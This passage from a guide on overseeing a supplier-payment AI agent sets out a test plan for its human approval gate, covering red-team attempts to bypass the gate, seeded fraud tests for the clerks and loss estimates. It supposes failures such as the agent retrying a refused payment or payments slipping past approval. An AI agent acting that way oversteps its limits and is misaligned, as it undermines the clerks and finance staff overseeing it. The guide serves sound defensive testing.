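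| Escalations fall | Fewer doubtful requests, or clerks have given up waiting | Compare escalations with waiting times, and seed a request that clerks can't settle alone |
| Clerks miss more tests in the afternoon | Tiredness, or harder tests later in the day | Assign the tests to times at random |

A lack of contests is the easiest of these symptoms to mistake for success. If three clerks see an obviously wrong flag and none of them reports it, the company can't assume they agree with the other flags they didn't report. Answers to the anonymous question then help to show whether the clerks didn't know about "Report a mistake", were afraid to use it or thought nobody would respond.

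If refusals rise, confusing evidence may be the cause. In one version of the experiment by Chen and colleagues, some of the evidence didn't say which option it described. This problem was cited in about 60% of the wrong rejections, and labelling the evidence sharply reduced them. A clerk who sees "Complaint about a changed account" without a supplier's name might refuse a good payment for the same reason.

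### A test plan for the supplier-payment agent

Suppose three clerks share the work of reviewing the agent's 96 prompts a day. The owner could test the design in five steps.

1. **Try to break the gate.** Before launch, the security team connects a copy of the system to a test bank account. It changes an account number after approval, lets the agent retry a refused payment, leaves an escalation unanswered past its deadline, tries to approve $80,000 as a clerk and cuts the bank connection from a phone. If any money leaves when it shouldn't, the launch waits. This step comes first because the clerks' judgement is irrelevant if "Refuse" doesn't stop a payment.

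2. **Compare the old and new prompts.** Six people from the finance department each judge 40 imitation requests, 20 with each prompt. Half of the requests are harmful, and each request appears with the old prompt for some people and the new prompt for others. This gives 60 harmful requests per prompt, enough to detect a large improvement but not a small one. The owner compares *d′*, the two approval rates and the time people take.

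3. **Run seeded tests for 12 weeks.** The gate shows two tests a week, at random times and to randomly chosen clerks. They include a new account announced by email, a phone number that appears only in that email, a second record for an existing supplier and an invoice just under the clerk's limit. The clerk catches a test by refusing it, escalating it or reporting it. If the clerk approves it, the gate immediately shows what they missed.

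4. **Check the real work every week.** A colleague from outside the team rechecks every refusal and 20 random approvals, and compares the bank statement with the gate's log. The owner records waiting times, changed outcomes and upheld contests. The clerks answer the questions about perceived freedom in the first and last weeks, since they may not notice a missing choice straight away.

5. **Decide in advance what the results will change.** If clerks miss the same kind of test twice, the owner changes the prompt or the gate's rules before considering more training. If the bank statement shows a payment that bypassed the gate, the owner finds out why the clerk avoided it.

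The finance manager, who accepted the risk of the deployment, also needs to know how much money the missed requests could cost. Suppose the clerks catch 18 of the 24 tests, or 75%, with a 95% interval from 55% to 88%. If 10 in every 10,000 requests are dangerous, the team will see about 24 dangerous requests in a working year and approve about six of them. At $50,000 each, those six would cost $300,000. Based on the interval alone, the team could approve anywhere from three to eleven, and real frauds may be harder to spot than the tests.

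Few finance managers would accept that loss, even though a catch rate of 75% is far better than the 13.6% in Anthropic's study. A better prompt or more tests might raise the rate a little. It would probably help more if the gate blocked every payment to a new account until someone other than the clerk had phoned the supplier on a number already on file. The owner would then test that rule the same way, and repeat the test whenever the agent gets a new model or a new clerk joins the team.
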